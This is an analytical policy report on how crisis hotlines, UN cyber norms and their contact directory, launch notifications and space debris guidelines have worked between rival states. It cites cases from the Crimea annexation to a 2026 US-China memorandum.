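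Lines between working-level officers have sometimes stayed open when senior leaders stopped taking calls. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Anthony notes, NATO cut practical cooperation with Russia but kept channels between its top commanders and the chief of the Russian general staff. In the weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff declined calls from their American counterparts. Yet in the first days of the war, the two militaries opened a new line between the American headquarters in Stuttgart and the defence ministry in Moscow. By late November, the Americans had used it once, to raise a concern about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine.

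### India and Pakistan: one accident and one ceasefire

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally launched an unarmed supersonic cruise missile. It crossed into Pakistan, flew more than 100 kilometres in under four minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging buildings but killing nobody.

The Indian and Pakistani armies had set up a hotline between their directors general of military operations after the 1971 war, and staff on both sides had long used it for weekly calls. Pakistan complained that India had not immediately warned it of the launch. Pakistan's military made the incident public on 10 March, and India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance.

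The failure was India's, as the side that had to call. Its air force needed time to find out what had happened, and reporting such an error to an enemy is humiliating. India's first explanation was also incomplete. In August the air force dismissed three officers after finding that they had deviated from standard procedure. Within minutes of the launch, India could honestly have told Pakistan only that the missile was unarmed and that nobody had ordered the launch, but that was the information Pakistan most needed. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident.

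The same hotline worked better in the fighting of May 2025. India bombed sites in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's operations chief, said his side tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart immediately afterwards, but the Pakistanis brusquely refused and warned of a severe response. Three days of drone, missile and air attacks followed. At 3.35 pm Indian time on 10 May, the Pakistani operations chief, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called Ghai, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 pm. Both sides reported violations that night, but the ceasefire then held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

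Accounts differ on how much the call contributed to the ceasefire. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and Pakistan thanked him for mediating. India insists that the two armies settled it directly. American officials had been telephoning both capitals, so the political decision to stop may have come before the call. The officers still had to agree on a time and pass it down to thousands of troops, and they could do this within 90 minutes because each knew the other could give the order.

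### A nuclear channel for a cyber complaint

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three communication links for cyber incidents. Their national computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry questions and warnings about attacks that appeared to come from the other country. A direct voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The UN has since created a directory of cyber contacts open to all its members, but the 2013 arrangement had the advantage of using an office already staffed around the clock.

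The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. US intelligence agencies had already publicly blamed Russia for stealing and leaking Democratic Party emails, and hackers had probed state election systems. The Obama administration warned Russia through the nuclear centres and added that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace. It chose this channel partly to show how seriously it took the matter.

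Russia did reply, and its foreign ministry later said that it had answered American enquiries through the centres between October 2016 and January 2017. The ministry also said that Washington had refused to let it publish the correspondence. American officials saw no attempt to alter votes on election day, but they could not tell whether the message was the reason, since Obama had already warned Putin in person in September. The leaks of stolen emails continued until the election.

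The United States and Russia had designed the cyber links to clear up misunderstandings, such as when criminals in one country attack a power company in the other. In 2016, however, Washington believed it was facing a deliberate operation by the Russian state. A hotline can deliver a threat as reliably as a reassurance, but it doesn't give the recipient any new reason to comply.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

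China and the United States have had a presidential telephone link since 1998 and a line between their defence ministries since 2008, to which they added video in 2015. These links have helped little in emergencies, according to Freeman and McFarland. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the ship's crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return and then ignored them. Nobody seems to have used the defence line.

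In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Neither the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the top US general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. Beijing then cancelled talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings on maritime safety.

The clearest refusal came on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had drifted across the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese ministry declined the call, though American officials had thought the line was meant for this kind of event. The ministry later said it had refused because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

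Military contacts returned after the presidents met in November 2023. Austin spoke with China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, the following April (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). Seven months later, Dong declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos after a new American arms sale to Taiwan. This was the first breakdown in military talks in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

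Beijing did take one important call, in the autumn of 2020. Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might attack China before the American election, and Milley used the defence line to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit Track 2 dialogue (meetings of experts who do not formally represent their governments), because participants had told the Pentagon what was worrying the Chinese. China's leaders wanted this message and had time to decide to take the call.

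### Can Chinese officers not answer, or will they not?

Freeman and McFarland argue that the Chinese system passes orders down much better than it passes information up. Junior officials who spoke to a foreign government on their own initiative would risk accusations of foreign influence. So nobody wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

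Michael Swaine reached a similar view after more than 15 years of crisis simulations with Chinese scholars and retired officers. His manual for American officials, the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (2026), advises them not to treat early silence as hostile, since senior leaders may still be trying to agree. He also writes that lower-level officers tend to delay or hide bad news for fear of punishment. That would slow a Chinese warning about an accident as well as a reply to an American warning.

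Bureaucracy cannot be the whole explanation, though. In 2023 the ministry decided not to talk and gave a political reason. China also treats its neighbours differently, which it would not do if its army were simply unable to answer. It has repeatedly avoided using its hotline with the Philippines but has agreed to a new one with Vietnam's navy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

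Freeman and McFarland offer several reasons why Beijing might prefer not to answer. Chinese leaders compare crisis lines to seat belts for speeding drivers, and think they would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported that a Chinese defence spokesman dismissed American talk of a hotline that year because the United States was building up its forces in the region. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick reassurance would give up those chances. Hu Bo, a scholar at Peking University, adds that openness is riskier for the weaker side. China takes a similar view of the rules for encounters at sea, where the risk of an accident adds to the pressure on American patrols.

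The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Freeman and McFarland favour a text link that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying, an idea they take from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl. A junior officer could then confirm receipt without committing anyone, while the leadership worked on an answer. This would help if messages go unanswered because officers need approval to reply. It would not help if the leadership wants Washington to worry, since the officer will then have orders not to acknowledge the message.

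The usual argument for building such links anyway is that a few translators and a secure line cost far less than a warship, and would be well worth the money if a single message prevented a war. The 2020 call shows that even a line with a poor record may be worth having. Freeman and McFarland largely accept this. They want Washington to keep negotiating but to stop planning as if Beijing will answer, and to maintain quieter contacts that Beijing would have less reason to suspend. The two countries' ambassadors held regular talks of this sort from the 1950s until Kissinger's visit to Beijing in 1971, although neither government recognised the other.

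An unreliable hotline carries a risk in addition to its financial cost. American commanders who expect an answer and get none may take the silence for hostility. Washington could reduce this risk without China's agreement by training its own officers to expect delays.

### The memorandum of September 2026

The latest attempt to improve the military lines began in November 2025, when the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Dong Jun agreed in Malaysia to set up channels that Hegseth said would "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. By July 2026 a senior Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, had told an audience at the Chinese embassy that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026). He also said Washington wanted the contacts to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics".

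At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, the two sides announced that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The separate channel for AI incidents came out of the same summit.

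Officials from the US and Chinese militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for their working group on crisis communication. *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises the American account, says they discussed "additional channels". Neither that summary nor the Chinese ministry's statement on the meeting mentions the memorandum on preventing military incidents. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Tserkovny, 2026) cites a mid-November South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing talks on the memorandum, and that the two sides hoped to finish before the presidents met again in Shenzhen.

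That meeting took place on 19 November, and no signature was announced. At a three-way summit with the American and Russian leaders the same day, Xi called for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). His call suggests that he did not regard the work as finished. A week later a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry whether it would welcome a visit by Hegseth. The spokesman spoke of regular dialogue and gave no date, according to China Military Online's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

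The memorandum therefore appears to have still been unsigned at the start of December 2026. If the South China Morning Post's sources are right, the delay came from Washington, which fits Freeman and McFarland's observation that Beijing is often willing to negotiate about crisis lines. Neither government has published a draft. The most useful provision would require each side to acknowledge messages within a short deadline and to name duty officers who are authorized to do so.

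## What have the cyber norms talks produced, and do states use it?

Governments have negotiated about state conduct in cyberspace at the United Nations for more than twenty years. They have agreed on eleven voluntary norms, eight confidence-building measures and, since 2026, a permanent forum. They have also set up a directory of contacts, which extends the hotline from pairs of rivals to all UN members, and about two-thirds have joined. There is far less evidence that any of this has changed what rival intelligence services and armed forces do.

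### Eleven norms and sixteen measures

The UN talks began in small groups of government experts. The first group failed to agree on a report in 2005. The second, in 2010, recommended little more than exchanging views, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a history of the talks for UNIDIR. The 2013 report suggested that states name national contacts, and the 2015 report proposed a directory of them.

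The 2015 group, which had experts from twenty countries including the United States, Russia and China, also wrote the eleven norms. The General Assembly called on all UN members to follow the group's report. Several norms cover assistance and good practice, such as helping a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack and reporting software flaws responsibly. Under others, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm its computer emergency response teams (the technicians who deal with incidents), or let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

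The norm on infrastructure covers only activity that breaches a state's obligations under international law and intentionally causes damage or impairs a service. Spying on a power company's network doesn't clearly break the norm, and neither does hiding software there that could cut off the power later, so intelligence services kept most of their freedom.

The OSCE, whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted eleven cyber confidence-building measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Members may name contacts, share their national strategies and consult one another when an incident threatens to cause tension. Puscas notes that they also agreed to exchange lists of technical terms, with a common glossary as a longer-term aim. Some states later proposed a glossary at the UN, but others objected that it would take too long and probably fail.

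Work on the OSCE measures has become routine. The OSCE's representative told the UN in July 2026 that a working group meets four times a year and that 26 members have volunteered to promote particular measures. The national contacts held their sixth annual meeting in Vienna that June, more than four years into open war between two members, Russia and Ukraine.

### From working group to permanent mechanism

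The UN expert group that followed the 2015 one broke down in 2017, largely over how international law applies to cyber operations. The General Assembly then set up a new expert group and a working group open to all UN members, and both agreed on reports in 2021. A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025. Its members tried to keep communication channels open after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

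That group agreed on the eight global confidence-building measures, four in 2023 and four in 2024. Under the 2023 measures, governments are to use the contact directory, keep talking, share strategies and laws, and hold joint exercises. The 2024 measures cover technical assistance, training, the protection of critical infrastructure and work with private companies. None of the measures involves a government announcing, admitting or stopping an operation, whereas even under the weak Helsinki rules of 1975, armies had to announce their own manoeuvres. Dominioni reports that a few states proposed more openness about cyber capabilities but that no others supported them.

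The working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). The report created the Global Mechanism, the UN's first permanent body on cyber issues. According to Weber (2025), in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions*, Germany and its partners had kept out a Russian proposal for a binding treaty. Some governments still think the existing rules need only better implementation, while others want new law.

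So far the Mechanism's work has mostly been organisational. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that delegates left New York in March 2026 without agreeing on an agenda or on who would lead the working-level groups. They settled enough to hold the first full session from 20 to 24 July, where delegations made 324 statements and which ended with a plan for further work. Two thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, and the next plenary will consider their results in 2027. Russia used the July session to press for binding agreements, changes to the directory and cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian information-security association.

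Every decision in the Global Mechanism needs consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil-society organisation, warned in April that this could slow progress if states treat consensus as unanimity. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, seemed to share the worry. In her closing remarks, she asked delegations not to turn her first proposal into "an endless negotiation over every word" (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026).

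### How the contact directory works

The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs opened the directory of national contacts on 9 May 2024. A government can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. Russia first proposed the scheme. According to PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*, the diplomatic contact arranges consultations and deals with political questions, while the technical contact shares data about threats and incidents and offers assistance. Germany has named its foreign ministry as the diplomatic contact and its cybersecurity agency as the technical one.

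Suppose malicious software disables hospitals in one country and the traffic comes from servers in another. The victim country's technical contact can send the network addresses and times to the other country and ask it to investigate the servers. Its diplomatic contact can ask whether the other government knows about the attack. The other country has no duty to answer either message.

Twice a year the UN office sends every contact an unannounced test email and asks for a reply within 48 hours. If a contact doesn't reply, the office writes to that country's UN mission so that the mission can correct the entry. An official reported the results of the December 2024 test to the working group two months later (transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, 2025). Of 281 contacts in 112 countries, 179 replied in time, 22 replied late and 67 did not reply. Every contact replied in 46 countries,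 and none did in 20.

About 64 percent therefore met the deadline. The test fell two weeks before Christmas, and the directory was only seven months old, so later results may be better. But the test sets a low standard. It shows only that somebody read an email within two days, and a destructive program can spread around the world in a few hours. The Dominican Republic has asked the UN to share response figures, arguing that having a name on a list doesn't guarantee that an official can answer at any hour. Russia also wants states to learn the test results, to deal with what it calls "dead contacts".

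In March 2025 the office ran the first simulation, a three-hour online exercise about a fictional incident. The UN offered it only in English because of practical and financial limits. States have made less progress on a standard message form, which would save officials from writing each request from scratch. The office circulated an example in 2025, but states had not adopted one by the July 2026 session. Thailand wanted the form to indicate urgency and confidentiality. Russia thought the example suitable for diplomats but too vague for technicians, who need exact data about an attack. Côte d'Ivoire warned against procedures that would slow an emergency message.

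### Who has used it, and for what?

Membership of the directory rose from 92 states at the launch to 116 in February 2025 and 125 in July 2026, by Russia's count. The UN has 193 members, and growth has slowed, with nine states joining between those last two dates. Joining also requires little of a state. Vanuatu pointed out that in small governments the same few officials often handle the directory, a separate cybercrime network, regional contacts and links between technical teams.

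The best public account of the directory in use is a complaint by Germany, which told the July session that "a certain state" kept sending it identical messages, even after its cybersecurity agency had confirmed receipt and explained which other authority needed to be involved. In the same debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Russia said that some governments ignored its requests for political reasons, especially those that accused other states of cyberattacks. Neither country named the other, so the two complaints may not concern the same messages. No government appears to have published an example of rivals using the directory to calm a dispute.

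The complaints reflect a disagreement about what the directory is for. Russia presents it as an alternative to public accusations, which it calls unsubstantiated. On this view, a government that suspects an attack should send its evidence to the other side's specialists. European governments regard the directory as a backup. According to EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), it helps when officials do not know whom to call and should not replace contacts that already work. The two uses are compatible in principle, but a victim that believes the other government ordered the attack has good reason to withhold its evidence, which would reveal what it had detected and how.

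### Who did it, and did they mean it?

A naval captain can usually identify and film the ship that harassed his own. The victim of a cyber operation starts with traces on its own machines, such as malicious code or the address of a server. The server may belong to an innocent company in a third country that the attackers have hacked. Investigators compare the code, the servers and the attackers' habits with earlier cases, which may point to a known group. They then have to establish whether that group works for a government, and the best evidence often comes from spying that the victim will not disclose.

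Attackers can also plant false clues. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had forged the resemblance. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

A Slovak minister suggested, without publishing proof, that a January 2025 cyberattack on Slovakia's land registry came from Ukraine. But at the UN the following month, the EU's diplomatic service cited the attack while describing the harm done by actors linked to Russia, according to EU Cyber Direct's *All's not quiet on the western front*. The attack looked like ransomware, which criminals use to extort money, so it may not have been a state operation.

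Intent is harder to establish than authorship. A spy who wants to read a power company's files and a saboteur who wants to cut off its electricity both begin by breaking into its network, and their behaviour may look the same for months. Damage can also spread further than the attacker planned. A government could truthfully say it had not meant to hit a victim, but only by admitting the operation. It would face the same difficulty in giving any warning about a runaway AI agent.

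States have nevertheless become much more willing to name those they hold responsible. In 2024, Estonia accused Russian military intelligence of attacking its ministries in 2020. A four-year investigation can support criminal charges or sanctions, but it can't help a government decide how to respond right after an attack. Under the 2015 norms, states should consider the wider context and the difficulty of attribution before they react. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't give them a shared method for establishing the facts.

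### State operations since 2015

The norms were months old when hackers cut off electricity to more than 230,000 people in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015, an attack described in a chronology at the National Security Archive. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence for that attack and for NotPetya, which began in June 2017 with a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread far beyond Ukraine, crippling the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck and reaching even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Russia denied responsibility.

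NotPetya is hard to reconcile with the norm against damaging infrastructure, which Russia had endorsed two years earlier. Chatham House's *Cyberattack Revelations Appear to Undercut Russia's UN Efforts* described the same contradiction more broadly, with Moscow calling for rules based on sovereignty while others were exposing its operations abroad.

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disrupted Ukrainian military communications and cut connections elsewhere in Europe. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) links many of the operations that followed to a mix of Russian agencies and proxies, which are groups that act for a state without formally belonging to it. Proxies make attribution harder and let a government claim it has kept to the norms.

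China's best-known operations have involved access more than damage. American agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, and had kept its access for at least five years in some cases. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a future conflict. China denied the allegations. If the Americans are right, the intrusions are among the most threatening in peacetime, yet they may not have breached the infrastructure norm because nothing had stopped working.

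Two cases from December 2025 suggest that little has changed in Europe. Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over a cyberattack and a disinformation campaign during its federal election, according to Online.UA's *Germany accuses Russia of large-scale cyberattack and disinformation campaign*. At the end of the month, attackers damaged control equipment at Polish wind and solar farms. Investigators suspected Russia but disagreed about which Russian service was responsible.

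Western states conduct cyber operations too. On the day of the 2018 American midterm elections, US Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread political propaganda. In October 2025, China accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's national time. These cases differ greatly in the harm they caused, but no major power has given up operations in other countries' networks because of the UN talks.

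### The US-China pledge on commercial theft

The clearest measurements concern a promise that the United States and China made outside the UN. On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, President Xi and President Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover political or military espionage, so it would not have applied to a recent theft from the US government, in which hackers whom American officials linked to China took the personnel records of more than 21 million people.

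In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of Chinese intrusions. The company had followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests, and it identified 262 break-ins from early 2013 onwards, 182 of them in the United States. The groups were active in about 60 networks a month in early 2013 and in fewer than ten by May 2016.

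FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge alone doesn't explain it. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption, which probably stopped some officers from stealing for private clients. By the summer of 2015 Washington was openly preparing sanctions. The pledge may have confirmed a change that Beijing was already making for its own reasons and could now gain something from.

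Some of the decline may also be only apparent, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, and more careful hackers would have left fewer traces. American prosecutors say that from about 2014 a group working with China's Ministry of State Security broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave it access to many clients at once. They say the group continued throughout the supposed lull. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported Chinese attempts to hack seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge.

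Like FireEye, US intelligence agencies saw a decline, telling Congress as late as February 2018 that Chinese cyber espionage was well below its level before September 2015. That November, Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. Prosecutors announced charges against two members of the group in December. China denied breaking its promise. By then the threat of sanctions had lost much of its force because the two countries were in a trade war and Washington was already imposing tariffs. Nobody has published a continuation of FireEye's series, so the return of the thefts is less well measured than their decline.

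The pledge probably did reduce commercial theft for two or three years, although the threat behind it and Xi's reforms may have mattered more than the text. It also covered one kind of conduct that private companies could observe and count, while most of the UN norms are too broad for that.

### Habits without restraint?

Defenders can point out that the talks continued and produced the directory while Russia was at war with Ukraine and most Western governments were arming Kyiv. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) describes falling participation in several older measures, but the cyber directory is still growing. West African states have adopted their own regional measures with German support. A small government benefits from knowing whom to call, even if no great power changes its behaviour.

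Such relationships have helped in real emergencies, though mostly between friendly states. After an attack on its health system in 2025, Tonga received rapid help from partners it already knew, and it later named the attackers jointly with Australia and New Zealand. After a ransomware crisis in its region, the Dominican Republic told the UN that the response had relied mostly on direct cooperation between technical teams. It said the formal measures had helped beforehand, by building enough trust for a government to accept assistance.

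Critics can answer that trust was never the main obstacle for Tonga and Australia. Rivals have continued their cyber operations throughout the negotiations, and the better-documented messages between them have led to quarrels about who ignored whom. Defenders can reply that states may have held back from worse attacks because of the norms, but this is hard to test because an attack that never happened leaves no record. Fear of retaliation and the wish to keep valuable access secret would also produce the same restraint.

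Russia and the United States briefly got more out of direct talks. Presidents Putin and Biden agreed at Geneva in June 2021 to begin consultations on cybersecurity. Putin complained at the time that the United States had ignored all of Russia's enquiries about incidents, while Russia had answered every American one, according to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang that had attacked American companies, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. The consultations ended after Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later. During those few months both governments had an interest in stopping criminals, and neither had to restrain its own intelligence services.

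## What do space debris rules and launch notices show about voluntary restraint?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a government follows the UN's cyber norms, because states hide their cyber operations. Radars and telescopes make space much easier to watch, so researchers can measure how well states and companies follow some of the voluntary rules that limit debris. Other arrangements cover launch notices and warnings about possible collisions. The record also includes four satellites that governments have destroyed with missiles since 2007.

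### What the debris rules ask for

Objects in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second, fast enough for a one-centimetre fragment to disable a satellite. Each collision creates more fragments, which can cause further collisions, a chain reaction that NASA scientist Donald Kessler described in 1978. In 1993 the American, Russian, European and Japanese space agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee to work on the problem. Nine other agencies, including China's and India's, joined later.

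In its 2002 guidelines, the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee asked operators not to shed parts such as lens covers, to drain fuel tanks and batteries at the end of a mission so that they don't explode, to avoid collisions, and to clear dead satellites out of the busiest regions. The UN General Assembly endorsed a similar set in 2007, and a UN committee added broader guidelines in 2019. None of these texts is legally binding, though some governments have written comparable rules into their licences.

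Under the best-known rule, a satellite or rocket stage orbiting below 2,000 kilometres should fall back to Earth within 25 years of the end of its mission. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings an object down from 400 kilometres in a year or two, but from 800 kilometres it can take more than a century. An operator can therefore comply by choosing a low orbit or by keeping enough fuel to descend later.

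Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator about 36,000 kilometres up, have no air to slow them, so their operators are supposed to raise them into a "graveyard" orbit. The minimum height of this orbit above the geostationary ring, in kilometres, is 235 + 1,000 × C × A/m, where C measures how strongly sunlight pushes the satellite, A is its area in square metres and m is its mass in kilograms. Light, broad satellites have to go higher because sunlight disturbs their orbits more.

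Many specialists now consider 25 years too long. The US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses commercial satellites, adopted a five-year limit in 2022. The European Space Agency (ESA) did the same for its own missions in 2023.

### Who meets the limits

ESA has published a report on the state of Earth's orbits every year since 2017. In the latest edition, ESA (2026) estimated how many low-orbit satellites whose missions had ended since 2020 would meet each limit.

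| Mass of satellite | Meets the 25-year limit | Meets a 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10–100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

The high compliance rates for the smallest satellites are weak evidence of restraint. Most of these satellites have no engine and comply only because a rocket released them in a low orbit. Even among the largest satellites, 37 percent met the 25-year limit without their operators doing anything. Only about 15 percent made a controlled re-entry or moved out of an orbit that would have kept them up too long. Another 39 percent stayed in such an orbit and made no attempt to leave it.

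Large constellations, fleets of satellites that work together, account for most of the good result among satellites weighing between 100 and 1,000 kilograms. About half the satellites in this class took some disposal action even though their orbits already met the 25-year limit. The share of rocket stages that operators steer back into the atmosphere also rose, from 10 percent to more than 65 percent in a decade, and ESA links part of that rise to constellation launches.

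In each year of the past decade, between 70 and 90 percent of retiring geostationary satellites reached a proper graveyard orbit. Moving a satellite there is a more demanding test of restraint because it uses fuel that could have kept the satellite earning money for a few more months.

All these figures are estimates, and they shift a little between editions because solar activity changes how quickly objects fall. They are also too low to solve the problem. Operators commonly aim for 90 percent success, but ESA thinks the rate will have to approach 100 percent. In its simulations, debris in low orbit keeps growing through collisions even if all launches stop.

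### Telling others about a launch

A 1975 convention requires states to register their space objects with the UN. Each entry gives the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the satellite's "general function". Governments can describe the function vaguely, and Russia often writes only that a satellite serves its defence ministry. ESA finds that states are registering satellites sooner and filling old gaps in the register. But states usually submit entries after the launch, so registration cannot reassure those who detect a rocket going up.

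Missile tests need earlier notice because a test and an attack look alike in the first minutes. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and gives the planned date, the launch area and the place where the warheads should land. For a submarine launch, it may name only a body of water or a quarter of an ocean, so that it doesn't reveal the vessel's position.

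A launch notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket to study the northern lights. It had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian early-warning crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

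The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 opened the practice to all states. Members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to report each year on their programmes, and Austria passes the messages on. The code isn't binding, and its two largest participants did not follow it consistently at first. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, and the United States sent none until 2010. Membership has since reached 145 countries, according to the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Non-members include China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

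China gives notice of some launches. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and it told Washington before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* reports that a Chinese submarine launched what appeared to be another ballistic missile towards the Pacific on 6 July 2026. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed they had received a warning. The US State Department complained that the warning came only a few hours before the test and lacked detail, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*.

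The United States, Japan and 39 other countries responded in August by calling for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches. Each notice would give the general class of missile, the time window, the launch area and the direction of flight. In their statement, which Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, they maintain that regular notices "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs". China may disagree, because a day's warning gives rivals time to send ships and aircraft to record the test. China has more to lose from that while its submarine missiles are still in development.

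### What outlasted New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits informally, but Washington did not respond, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty had already lost much of its transparency because inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

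The launch notices survived. When Russia tested its Sarmat intercontinental missile in May 2026, the Kremlin said it had notified the United States, Space War reported. According to the Russian state outlet RT, the Russian foreign ministry dismissed the 41-country appeal in August as legally unfounded. The ministry also said it did not consider the appeal addressed to Russia, because Russia and the United States already exchange such notices. These accounts come from Moscow, but Washington could have contradicted them, since American satellites detect the heat of a missile launch.

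It probably helped that the 1988 agreement is legally separate from New START and did not expire with it. In July 2026 the United Nations reported its disarmament advisory board's finding that confidence-building measures weaken when the agreements they are linked to end, but that states tend to lose interest in measures that stand alone. Launch notices have kept both sides' interest because each still gains from them. The sender reduces the risk that its rival will mistake a test for an attack, and gives away little that the rival would not soon see for itself. A rival usually could not see an AI deployment in the same way.

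### Warnings between satellite operators

Tracking centres forecast orbits several days ahead and look for pairs of objects that will pass dangerously close. An operator that receives a warning can move its satellite slightly, but if both operators move without consulting each other, they may create a new danger, so they need to agree on who will stay put.

In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, over Siberia. It was the first collision between two intact satellites. The US military then began sending warnings to operators around the world, including those in Russia and China.

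NASA and its Chinese counterpart communicated poorly for years. US law restricts NASA's dealings with China, and the agencies communicated by email. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, said NASA would tell the Chinese it planned to steer around their satellite and ask them to hold still, but often got no reply. Once, the Chinese moved their satellite anyway, though no harm followed. In 2021 Beijing complained to the UN that SpaceX's Starlink satellites had come dangerously close to its space station. Washington answered that China had never contacted it about the approaches and that they had posed no real danger.

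On 1 October 2025 the Chinese space agency initiated contact with NASA to warn of a close approach. It recommended that NASA hold still and offered to manoeuvre instead. "That's the first time that's ever happened," Drew told a conference in Sydney the next day, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*. Others there had also noticed that China was becoming more willing to coordinate. They did not know whether it now cared more about keeping orbits safe or simply had more satellites to lose as it built its own constellations.

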